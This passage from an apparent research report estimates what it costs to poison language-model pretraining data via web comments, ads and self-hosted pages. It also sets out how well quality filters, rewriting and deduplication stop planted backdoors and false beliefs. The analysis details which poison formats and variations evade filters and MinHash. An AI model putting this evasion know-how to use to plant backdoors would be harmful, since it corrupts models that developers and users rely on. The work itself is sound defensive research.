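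A different developer's filters could change the number of posts needed far more. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reconstructions of three pipelines. The one for C4, an older corpus, kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. If pages with planted comments survived at the same rates, and extraction still kept 71.9% of the comments, the attacker would need about 2,300 posts for C4, 4,000 for FineWeb and 174,000 for DCLM. The DCLM figure is uncertain because only about four pages in the sample survived. The attacker can't choose the pipeline and often won't know which one the developer uses.

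### The price of posting

If posting a comment by hand costs $1.25, the same as a Wikipedia edit, 6,300 posts cost about $7,900, or about $32 for each document that reaches the corpus. On the same assumption, getting a poisoned Wikipedia article into the snapshot costs between $4 and $19, but the article must still pass the developer's filters to reach the corpus.

Posting by software would be much cheaper. At a hypothetical one cent per post, the campaign costs $63, or 25 cents per document. If only one post in ten stays up, the totals rise to $79,000 by hand and $630 by software. The text accounts for 2.5% of the cost by software and 0.02% by hand, so even a large error in its price would barely change the total. An error in the price of posting, or in the share of posts that stay up, would change the total by about the same factor.

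Finding the pages adds little, since Graf and colleagues did their own search on stored copies without visiting the sites.

### Advertisements and better writing

Advertising might be an easier way for an attacker to get poisoned text onto other people's pages and into a crawl. An advertiser can buy space on thousands of websites through an automated exchange, at a known price, and the owners don't approve each advertisement.

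Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl. They examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because a script fills them in the visitor's browser and Common Crawl doesn't run it. Nearly all the others were unidentifiable, 0.15% were image banners, and none contained a text advertisement.

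The team then revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts, which should capture more advertisements. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them loaded the advertisement in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% put text directly into the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code. Browsers separate advertisements from pages for security reasons unrelated to AI training, but the separation also protects the training data.

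The result covers only automated advertising. The study excluded sponsored articles and other placements that a site's owner approves, because an attacker would struggle to arrange enough of them. Such placements appear as ordinary text on the page, so a crawler could well pick them up. An attacker who needs only 250 documents might be able to buy them, but nobody seems to have estimated the price or the survival rate.

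Spending more on the writing doesn't help much either. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments for three purposes: spreading false facts, defaming public figures and confusing a model about who made it. They put each comment into a simulated page, ran the page through the extraction and filtering steps, and told GPT-4.1 what had happened so it could try again. The comments didn't become significantly more likely to survive those steps over successive rounds.

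This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic, so better wording would have made little difference. An attacker who wants a higher p therefore has to choose better pages or write whole pages.

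### Publishing one's own pages

Attackers who publish on their own site control the whole page, and no moderator can remove it. The difficulty is getting the crawler to collect enough pages.

Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each domain based on the domain's harmonic centrality, as the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in *Mixture of questions* (2023), a thread on its mailing list. The crawler takes a site's highest-scoring addresses first and stops at the site's limit, according to another thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. An attacker who puts a million pages on a new domain may get only a few of them crawled.

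To raise the limit, an attacker needs links from other sites, and useful links are hard to fake. A site's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that site to this one. A thousand fake sites that link to the attacker's site, and that no other sites link to, add 1,000 to its score. If one real site that ten million others can reach in three steps links to the attacker, those ten million sites are four steps away and add 1/4 each, or 2.5 million in total. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* says harmonic centrality resists this kind of link farming better than PageRank, the measure Google made famous.

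Rankings also change slowly. Ostendorff compared sites' centrality ranks in releases up to 15 months apart and found correlations of at least 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Some sites may still climb quickly, but an attacker shouldn't rely on that. Good writing doesn't seem to get more of a site crawled either. Across 5.7 million sites, the share of known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to the quality of those pages (a correlation of −0.08).

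*Anti-AI in the Wild* searched for public addresses where people said they were serving machine-made text to AI crawlers, and found eight. Common Crawl had stored such text from three of them in the first six months of 2026, totaling 564 different documents. Most of the other five had kept their text out of the crawl through their own setup, for example by blocking AI crawlers or by building the page in the visitor's browser. Only one was missing from Common Crawl's records altogether.

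The number of documents Common Crawl stored varied widely between sites. Poison Fountain's feed generates a new text for every request, yet Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from it. It stored 495 from Nepenthes, a maze of linked pages that traps crawlers, and 4,353 from two sites run by the developer of a similar tool, Iocaine, which people hadn't advertised in this way. The Iocaine total shows that one person can get thousands of generated pages crawled without paying for placement. But the people behind all of these sites wrote well-known tools that others discuss and link to, so a stranger's new domain would probably do worse.

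Most crawled pages then fail the filters. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. For the maze's pages, which are closer to nonsense, the rates were 6.1%, 3.0% and 5.9%. The team could check one of these rates, FineWeb's 3.0% for maze pages, against a finished corpus. It searched two of FineWeb's source crawls, which held 36 maze pages, and found one of those pages in FineWeb, as the rate would predict.

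We can use these rates to estimate roughly what it would cost to get 250 documents into a corpus filtered like FineWeb. If 13% of crawled pages survive filtering, the attacker needs about 1,900 crawled pages. Four sites would supply them in six months if each had as many pages crawled as the maze did. A .com name costs about $11 a year wholesale, and hosting might cost $5 a month, so the four sites would cost around $160 for the six months, or 66 cents per document. That is more than the one cent it costs to post a comment with software, but far less than the cost of posting one by hand.

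Under the same assumptions, getting the 2,000 articles in the $5 vaccine attack past FineWeb's filters would take about 15,400 crawled pages, which means 31 sites for six months. The sites would cost about $1,300 and the writing $38. Getting the articles past DCLM's filters would take two million crawled pages and some 4,000 sites, for about $170,000. This last estimate depends on a survival rate of about one document in a thousand, measured on a sample of 968, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

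## What does filtering cost, and how much does it stop?

The survival rates in the previous section already account for developers' current filters, which select for useful text. To stop poison, a developer has to add a filter that screens for it or rewrite the text so that the poison no longer works. Most filters cost very little compared with training a model. The harder problem is finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions without knowing what they contain.

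### Prices, from cheapest to most expensive

Rules and blocklists come first, and they need only ordinary processors. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left them out of its cost estimate because they add so little compared with anything that needs a graphics chip. A blocklist stops only what someone has already listed. FineWeb's is meant to remove adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

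Small classifiers cost a little more. The simplest common type, fastText, scores a document by the words and short phrases it contains. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 80 processors could run one over 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours. At an assumed 5 cents per processor-hour, that is $4,000, or about $270 per trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 chip-hours on H100s to run the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages, over the same 15 trillion tokens. At $2 an hour, the rate used for Olmo 3, that is $800 per trillion. *Ultra-FineWeb* compares these 6,000 hours with fastText's 1,000, but fastText's 80 processors would use 80,000 processor-hours in that time, so it is cheaper only if a processor-hour costs less than 15 cents.

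A bigger classifier can label each page in more detail. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a model with half a billion parameters that labelled 23.6 billion documents by topic, page type and quality. Labelling these 24 trillion tokens took about 90,000 chip-hours on AMD's MI300X, or $7,500 per trillion tokens if those chips also cost $2 an hour.

The same team timed a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters on this task. It processed 1.4 documents per second on each chip, compared with 70 for the small model. Processing a trillion tokens with the larger model would cost about $390,000. It spent much of its time writing answers, which averaged 791 tokens, and a version that gave short answers without a long prompt was 4.5 times faster.

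Rewriting is the most expensive option because the model has to write out the whole corpus again. If the 32-billion-parameter model wrote new text as fast as it wrote its judgements, rewriting a trillion tokens would cost about $500,000.

| Method | Chip-hours per trillion tokens | Cost per trillion tokens | Cost for the Dolma 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and blocklists | No published figure | No published figure | No published figure |
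| fastText classifier | 5,300 (ordinary processors) | $270 | $1,600 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 400 | $800 | $4,700 |
| Half-billion-parameter labeller | 3,750 | $7,500 | $44,000 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, short answers | 43,000 | $87,000 | $510,000 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, long answers | 195,000 | $390,000 | $2.3 million |
| Rewriting by a 32-billion-parameter model | 250,000 | $500,000 | $3.0 million |

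The figures in the last three rows are rough because they are scaled up from a speed test on one kind of chip, but they are good enough to show where filtering stops being a minor expense. Rewriting the whole Dolma 3 mix would roughly double the $2.75 million cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Developers can save money by using a filter that needs little computing to choose which documents go to one that needs more. O'Brien and colleagues did this to remove text on dangerous biology from 550 billion tokens. A keyword list cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, and a classifier checked the rest. Building and running the most compute-intensive version took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About 70% of that was preparation, such as having a larger model write training examples for the classifier. In the defender's formula, this preparation belongs to the fixed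 cost G, which doesn't grow with the corpus.

### Finding 250 documents in ten billion

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of good documents it removes. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents, about as many as the Dolma 3 pool, and 250 of them are poisoned. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate removes 225 poisoned documents and ten million good ones, or about 44,000 good documents for each poisoned one.

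Losing ten million documents, or 0.1%, would matter only if the mistakes fell mostly on one subject, such as medicine or computer security. Much larger cuts have done little harm to general performance, and some have improved it. FineWeb-Edu leaves out 91% of FineWeb, and models trained on it do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although Wang and colleagues note that models trained on the full FineWeb overtook them on several other benchmarks after 380 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested four filter combinations. The strictest removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by half a point, while the other three raised it slightly. They replaced the removed text by drawing more from the remaining documents, which a developer with plenty of data can also do.

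The rarity of poison is a much bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place. Paying a person $15 an hour to spend one minute on each removed document would cost $2.5 million. Without this review, the developer might delete most of the poison and never learn that it was there, so nobody would block its source or warn other developers.

A second filter can do most of this sorting. Running the 32-billion-parameter judge on the ten million removed documents would cost about $4,000. If it had 90% recall, like the first filter, and wrongly flagged 1% of the good documents as poisoned, the developer would lose only 100,000 good documents. But the judge would also return some poisoned documents to the training data. If the two filters' errors are independent, overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%, and 47 poisoned documents would get through instead of 25.

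A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The best of the three rival filters found 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean data.

TraceGuard would be useful on a small dataset where poison is common. In a set of 10,000 examples with 500 poisoned, it would remove 492 poisoned examples and 513 good ones, so about half of what it flagged would be poison. With the same error rates, a filter for our ten billion documents would remove 540 million good ones, and only about one in 2.2 million of the documents it flagged would be poisoned. Researchers usually test their filters on small datasets where poison is common.

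### Planting more to make up for the losses

An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. If the filter has recall r, a share 1 − r of the poison survives, so the number of documents that must reach the filter is:

Documents needed = n / (1 − r)

An attacker who needs 250 documents in the final corpus must get 2,500 to the filter if its recall is 90%, and 25,000 if its recall is 99%. The table shows the cost of each at the rates from the previous section: one cent per comment posted by software, $1.25 per comment posted by hand, and 66 cents per document on the attacker's own websites.

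| Recall of the added filter | Documents that must reach it | Comments to post | Cost by software | Cost by hand | Cost with own websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 250 | 6,300 | $63 | $7,900 | $160 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 63,000 | $630 | $79,000 | $1,600 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 630,000 | $6,300 | $790,000 | $16,000 |

A filter needs very high recall to make much difference. Catching half the poison only doubles the attacker's work, and so does raising recall from 90% to 95%. Even at 99% recall, an individual could still carry out the software campaign.

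However, a campaign a hundred times larger is much harder to hide. If only one comment in ten stays up, an attacker would need to post 6.3 million comments for 25,000 to survive, equivalent to more than a third of the open comment pages in a Common Crawl release. Getting the same number through on Wikipedia would take about 385,000 edits at the cautious success rate, more than twice what English Wikipedia receives in a day. Very good filtering might therefore stop these attacks by making them conspicuous, even when the attacker can afford them.

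The attacker also has to know or guess that there is a filter. A filter with 60% recall would stop an attacker who planted exactly 250 documents, because it would leave about 100, and 100 were too few to create the gibberish backdoor.

The formula assumes that every poisoned document has the same independent chance of being caught. Real filters respond to particular features, so if the documents are all alike, a filter may catch every one or none, and planting more of them makes little difference. An attacker who can download the filter can test different wordings in advance and plant only those that pass. Recall against those documents is what matters, and it may be far below the published figure.

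### Why quality filters miss fluent poison

Quality filters score usefulness, not truth, so fluent but false text or code should pass them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Anti-AI in the Wild* with Poison Fountain's faulty text and code. The filters that built the training data for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, removed 6.4% of Poison Fountain's code and 5.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, which is hardly better than deleting files at random. Reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code samples before filtering and in 65.2% of those that passed.

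Those filters check whether code is well formed, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was well formed. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 was trained on repositories and not on web pages.

Some classifiers rate the poison higher than real web pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 for educational value, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the poisoned text above its threshold for keeping a page, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. This is probably because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which tends to be informative.

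DCLM's full pipeline kept only 0.1% of this text. Most of the removals came from a simple rule that requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. This rule is a poor defence because it removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate, and an attacker could avoid it by writing in another style. When the team generated pages of nonsense, varying one formatting feature alone changed the share that FineWeb's filters kept from 16.4% to 91.9%.

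*Anti-AI in the Wild* also tested three older attacks that other researchers had shown to work on models, comparing each poisoned document with its clean version. The filters kept poisoned and clean versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and in one case they kept more of the poisoned versions.

Developers can also remove text with high perplexity. This should catch gibberish, but fluent poison is often more predictable than the web text around it. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, while FineWeb's was 42. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on three poisoned datasets of the kind developers use to improve benchmark scores. Set to remove at most 5% of the clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two.

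A filter that removed the most predictable text would have worked well on two of those datasets. In the tweet dataset, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones. But tweets are unusually messy, and on the open web the same filter would start by deleting well-edited writing. Attackers could also evade it by writing less smoothly.

### Filters that look for poison

O'Brien and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove. They started with 24,453 scientific papers on the dangerous subjects, used a large model to extract keywords from them, and trained their classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. A developer filtering out poison doesn't know what to look for, because poison can be about anything and its trigger can be any phrase.

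Their filter could also miss some documents and still work. The filtered models scored about 30% on tests of the unwanted knowledge, down from 40%, and still lacked that knowledge after long attempts to train it into them. A model probably needs many documents to learn a body of expert knowledge, so the few that the filter misses do little harm, whereas a few hundred missed poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

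A large model could in principle judge whether each document is suspicious without needing examples of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on poisoned examples that make a model reveal private training data. The judge model scored every example on safety, confidentiality and relevance to the task, and found at most 4.1% of the poison. Detectors that look for unusual examples caught up to 40% of the poison in some setups but none in others. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers about the right subject, so little in any single one looked suspicious.

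Filters that examine how the model responds to an example can do much better. *GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients, which measure how training on an example would change the model. It found every poisoned example in every fine-tuning dataset tested, though in several cases it removed more good examples than a rival method.

Filtering a whole corpus this way would be expensive, because calculating an example's gradient takes about as much work as training on it. Running the filter with a model as large as the one being trained would roughly double the cost of training. A smaller model would be cheaper but might not react to the poison in the same way. A filter that finds all 300 poisoned examples in a test could also still miss 1% of poisoned documents in use, which would let through 250 of an attacker's 25,000.

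Some harmful data is hard to detect even from the model's reaction to it. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained models on the same false facts presented in two ways. One presentation made the models misbehave much more widely, but the researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the two datasets. A method that scores data by the model's internal response also rated the two datasets about equally. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues also found that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

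The misbehaviour in *Knowingly Wrong* was broad enough for standard tests to catch after training. A backdoor is harder to catch this way. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned agents averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

Filters can still force attackers to use less effective wording. Graf and colleagues wrote their belief-manipulation texts in three formats: a chat between a user and an assistant, a question and answer with simple labels, and text with no labels. A rule could easily find the chat format. Before post-training, all three formats shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 percentage points. Afterwards, the remaining shift was 2.6 points for the chat format, 2.2 for the labelled questions, and zero for the unlabelled text. These are small differences in a small model, but they suggest that a simple rule against obvious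 labels could weaken this attack.

The same rule would do little against the agent backdoor, which worked best when written in plain prose. Hu and colleagues point out that such text has no template for a filter to match.

Developers could avoid judging the text by removing comments before they extract the rest of the page, as Graf and colleagues suggest. This would be cheap because comment software is easy to detect, and it would work regardless of what the comments contained. It wouldn't stop poison that the page's owner wrote. It would also delete good comments, and on the bicycle repair guide the best advice may well be a correction from a reader. Graf and colleagues also propose a milder version that filters comments separately from the page, so that a bad comment can't pass the quality threshold just because the article is good.

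### Rewriting the documents

Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, because models learn better from cleaner text. To see which poison survives rewriting, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the quality filters, planted poison in them, and split them into paragraphs of at most 225 words. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four attacks, with 257 to 310 documents each.

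| What had to survive | Share of documents where it did | Documents needed for each survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish answer after a trigger | 1.2% | 83 |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% | 100 |
| Trigger for complying with harmful requests | 6.7% | 15 |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 1.5 |

The rewriting model removed text that looked like a mistake but kept text that looked like information. Against the gibberish backdoor, rewriting works as well as a filter with about 99% recall, and the attacker would need to get roughly 21,000 documents to the rewriting step. Against belief manipulation, the attacker needs only 50% more documents than without rewriting.

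The attack on harmful requests falls in between. The trigger usually disappeared, but the harmful answer survived in 70.0% of documents. A document without the trigger can't plant the backdoor. The triggers in this test were meaningless strings, so a paraphrase could drop them without changing what the text meant. Rewriting would probably keep more of the triggers made from ordinary text, such as the file paths that worked best for Hu and colleagues, but the test didn't include any.

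Graf and colleagues checked the rewritten text but didn't train models on it, so the figures in the last column hold only if a surviving claim is as persuasive as the original. If it is less persuasive, an attacker would need more documents. They also tested only one rewriting model and one instruction. A developer could tell the model to leave out doubtful claims, but the model would have to identify which claims are false.

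Rewriting costs roughly $500,000 per trillion tokens, so few developers would rewrite a whole corpus only to remove poison. Those who already rewrite part of their data to improve its quality get the protection at no extra cost, but only for that part.

Rewriting can also damage good text. In the belief result, a third of the claims disappeared even though they were ordinary sentences. If rewriting affects honest comments the same way, they would lose roughly a third of their content. The question-and-answer layout survived in only 34.3% of the same documents. Code, poems, quotations and legal texts are at greater risk because their exact wording matters, and rewriting almost never preserved a word-for-word repetition. A developer could train on both the original and rewritten pages, but the originals would still contain the poison.

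## How much protection does deduplication give?

Most developers already remove identical and nearly identical documents for other reasons, so any protection this gives adds almost nothing to their costs. Deduplication stops an attacker who publishes one page many times, but it does little against one who pays for distinct texts or posts comments on other people's pages.

### Why developers do it anyway

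Web crawls contain many copies because crawlers return to the same pages, sites republish each other's articles, and menus and legal notices are repeated across pages. Training on copies wastes computing and makes a model more likely to memorise text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that weaker deduplication settings produced worse models. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), the developers of GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 all used MinHash, the standard method for finding near copies.

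Deduplication is also cheap. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) reports deduplicating about 2.5 billion documents from the Dolma 3 pool in five hours on eight machines. If each machine had 112 processor cores, like those in the paper's other tests, and a core costs 5 cents an hour, the run cost about $220. At the pool's average document length, that is roughly $100 per trillion tokens. Training the largest Olmo 3 model cost nearly half a million dollars per trillion tokens, so deduplication pays for itself if it removes one document in several thousand.

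### Exact copies and near copies

Developers usually start with exact matching, which computes a hash of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Ettinger and colleagues cut Dolma 3's web documents from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion this way. But any edit to a document's text changes its hash, so an attacker could easily evade exact matching alone.

MinHash compares wording instead. A program breaks each document into overlapping sequences, typically of five words (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both.

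Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so the program gives each document a short signature. It applies, say, 112 hash functions to all the document's sequences and keeps the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity. The program then divides each signature into b bands of r values, called rows, and compares two documents only if they agree on every row of at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, so:

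Chance of comparing two documents = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Suppose the bicycle guide has a 200-word page about chains, which contains 196 five-word sequences. Someone copies the page and changes four widely spaced words. Each change breaks five sequences, so the two pages share 176 of their 216 distinct sequences, and s is 0.81. Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 rows for FineWeb. With those settings, s^r is about 0.19, and the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − 0.19)^14, or 95%.

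Someone else paraphrases the page at the same length, and 60 of the original sequences survive. The two pages share 60 of 332 sequences, so s is 0.18 and the chance of a match is about 1 in 63,000.

| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8 rows) | Dolma 3 (26 bands of 11 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.81 (the near copy) | 95% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
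| 0.18 (the paraphrase) | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 6 million |

Using fewer bands would miss more near-duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, used 8 bands of 8 rows. Those settings give a 77% chance of detecting a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8, compared with 92% for FineWeb's settings.

### What happens to a campaign

These chances are for a single pair, but an attacker publishes many documents. FineWeb's program treats any two documents with a matching band as duplicates, joins each chain of matches into a cluster, and keeps one random document from each cluster. If an attacker publishes 250 versions of a page, and any two have a similarity of 0.5, each pair has only a 5% chance of matching. But each version should match about 13 others, so nearly all of them will probably end up in one cluster.

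Ettinger and colleagues check the actual similarity of the documents in each cluster before removing any. This protects good pages from accidental matches, but it would let most of those 250 versions through.

They also split the corpus into 32 parts and looked for near copies only within each part. If they assigned documents to parts at random, 250 near copies would be spread over all the parts, and up to 32 could survive, one in each. Splitting saves memory, which matters because a conventional index took about 6.5 kilobytes per document in tests by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' own program keeps its index on disk and can check each new batch against all earlier documents.

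When they ran it on documents from the Dolma 3 pool, which Ettinger and colleagues had already deduplicated, it removed about 2% of the first batch and 40% of the hundredth. The method doesn't check actual similarity, so some of the removed documents may have matched by accident. Still, the result suggests that many near copies had survived in different parts of the pool.

The next table estimates how many of 250 poisoned documents would survive deduplication alone. The FineWeb figures are for a single Common Crawl release.

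| What the attacker publishes | Left by FineWeb's method | Left by Dolma 3's method |
|---|---|---|
| One page, 250 times | 1 | 1 |
| 250 near copies (similarity 0.81) | 1 | About 32 |
| 250 paraphrases (similarity 0.18) | About 250 | 250 |
| One short comment on 250 different pages | 250 | 250 |

An attacker can overcome a filter with 90% recall by planting ten times as much, but exact matching removes every copy of a page after the first, no matter how many the attacker publishes. The attacker therefore has to buy distinct texts. At $5 per million tokens, 250 different documents of the length used in the gibberish experiment cost only $2.10.

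Belief manipulation is similar. Graf and colleagues reached their doses by repeating 40 short texts thousands of times. If an attacker published every repeat as a separate page, exact-match deduplication would leave only 40 pages. But the attacker could instead write 10,000 different texts, enough for the 500,000-token dose, for $2.50.

### Why comments escape

A comment is a small part of the page it appears on. If an attacker posts the same 38-word comment under two unrelated 2,000-word articles, the pages share 34 sequences out of about 4,000. Their similarity is 0.008, so the chance that MinHash compares them is effectively zero. This explains why deduplication made no difference to survival in the simulation by Graf and colleagues.

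Their test was also too small to show much about copies of the host pages. They sampled about one page in 12,000 from a single release, so the sample would rarely have included two copies of the same page. A full corpus contains many copies of some pages from different releases, and deduplicating those can help the attacker.

Suppose Common Crawl copied one of the guide's long pages 20 times, and only the last copy contains the planted comment. If the page is otherwise unchanged, exact matching reduces the 19 clean copies to one. The poisoned copy is about 98% similar to the remaining clean one, so the near-duplicate step will match them if both are in the same part of the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recent version, which here is the poisoned one. Keeping the oldest would favour the clean page but also fill the corpus with outdated text.

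Removing repeated passages is a better defence against pasted comments than removing whole duplicate documents. Li and colleagues distinguish the two because a page can have plenty of unique text and still carry text found on thousands of others. The method used for Dolma 3 looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly twice the length of a 38-word comment. *GneissWeb* sets the minimum at 50 tokens, keeping the first occurrence and deleting later ones. The simulated comments averaged about 50 tokens, so this rule would catch only the longer ones.

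A lower limit would catch more comments but also delete more common phrases, quotations and standard instructions. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes considering both a passage's length and how often it recurs, instead of always keeping exactly one copy.

If developers extracted comments separately, as Graf and colleagues suggest, they could run MinHash on the comments alone. Identical comments would then have a similarity of 1, whatever pages they came from, so the attacker would again have to pay for distinct texts.

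### Near copies still reinforce each other

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that small changes to repeated text hardly weaken a model's memorisation of it. If varying the text did weaken its effect on the model, evading deduplication would be more expensive. The study looked at copyright traps, unusual passages that authors plant in their work so they can later tell whether a model trained on it. Like an attacker, an author who plants a trap needs repeated text to survive deduplication.

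The team fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 books, each containing ten copies of its own 100-token passage. They measured how well they could distinguish these passages from ones the model hadn't seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in each book | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each altered copy | 0.87 |
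| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each altered copy | 0.68 |

Changing 4% of the tokens kept almost all the benefit of repetition. Evenly spaced changes were also enough to avoid a rule that removes repeats of 50 tokens. However, the experiment measured whether the model had memorised a passage, not whether it had learned a backdoor or a belief. It also used fine-tuning, so the effect in pretraining could differ.

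Near copies are common in ordinary data too. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined in The Pile had at least one other version that differed by no more than four tokens. A developer who removes only exact repeats will leave many of these near copies in the corpus.

### Some corpora now remove fewer copies

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 releases, expecting this to improve FineWeb. Doing so cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result did little better than models trained without deduplication. In the oldest releases, deduplication removed as much as 90% of the text because newer releases contained copies of it.

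The FineWeb team then trained one model on the text that deduplication had kept from a 2013 release and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting, perhaps because good pages stay online and appear in many releases. Deduplicating each release separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked better, so the team used that method for FineWeb.

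This choice helps an attacker whose pages stay online, because each release can contribute one copy of a poisoned page. The earlier estimate was that an attacker needs about 4,000 comments to get 250 documents past FineWeb's filters. If the crawler captured each page in five releases, 800 comments would produce the same number of documents, though repeated copies may be less effective than different pages.

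Other developers remove duplicates aggressively and then put some repetition back. Ettinger and colleagues describe a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, though they use a classifier to decide which pages to repeat. *FineWeb2* (2025) removes duplicates across all releases in each language but records how many copies each document had, so developers can repeat the widely copied ones. If a developer used these counts without checking who made the copies, an attacker could gain influence by posting many copies of a page.

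The case for removing fewer duplicates is weaker for small collections. *Primus* (2025) describes a selection of cybersecurity text from FineWeb that further deduplication cut from 1.21 billion to 0.23 billion tokens. A model trained on the smaller set clearly beat one trained on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original selection. Developers of specialised corpora may therefore be able to deduplicate more heavily, and get stronger protection against pasted text, without losing quality.

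### Matching by meaning

A developer can catch paraphrases by converting each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removing documents whose embeddings are very close to each other. Two pages that make the same false claim in different words could then count as duplicates.

Developers may soon have another reason to do this. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared how a model would change when trained on each of 1,000 web texts and on altered versions of them, such as translations into French, German and Chinese. In weak models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as language, but as models became more capable, a text and its translation changed them in increasingly similar ways. For a large model, documents with the same meaning can therefore be almost as redundant as exact copies.

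Matching by meaning costs far more than MinHash because a model has to process every document. Kazdan and colleagues used an embedding model with about 300 million parameters. Scaling down the cost of the half-billion-parameter labeller in the previous section gives roughly $4,500 per trillion tokens, or $42,000 for the Dolma 3 pool. A developer spending millions on training could afford that, but the estimate excludes the cost of comparing the embeddings.

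Losing good text is a bigger problem. Ten mechanics may independently explain how to replace a chain, and a strict rule could keep only one version. *CuraWeb* (2026) criticises the usual practice of removing everything above a fixed similarity score, such as 0.95, because different embedding models score the same texts differently. It proposes a softer rule that weighs several votes before removing documents with scores between 0.90 and 1.

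A fixed limit also becomes stricter as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million deduplicated documents and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Above about 10 million documents, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrank much faster than expected from the smaller samples. A limit that removes few legitimate pages in a small test could therefore remove many in a corpus of ten billion.

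The same shift appeared in machine-written text at about a tenth of the corpus size, which suggests that such text is less varied. An attacker's generated articles might be easier to group by meaning than by wording. A comment planted on the page of a long bicycle guide would still usually not be removed, because the page's embedding mostly reflects the guide.

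## What does it cost to track where data came from?

Filters and deduplication programs use only a document's text. Developers can also record who controlled a page, when its text first appeared and who else published it. These records are fairly cheap to keep but hard to interpret without a trustworthy reference. An image dataset can come with hashes of the original files, and Wikipedia has volunteers who revert bad edits. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a general crawl has neither, and an honest owner may change any amount of a page between crawls.

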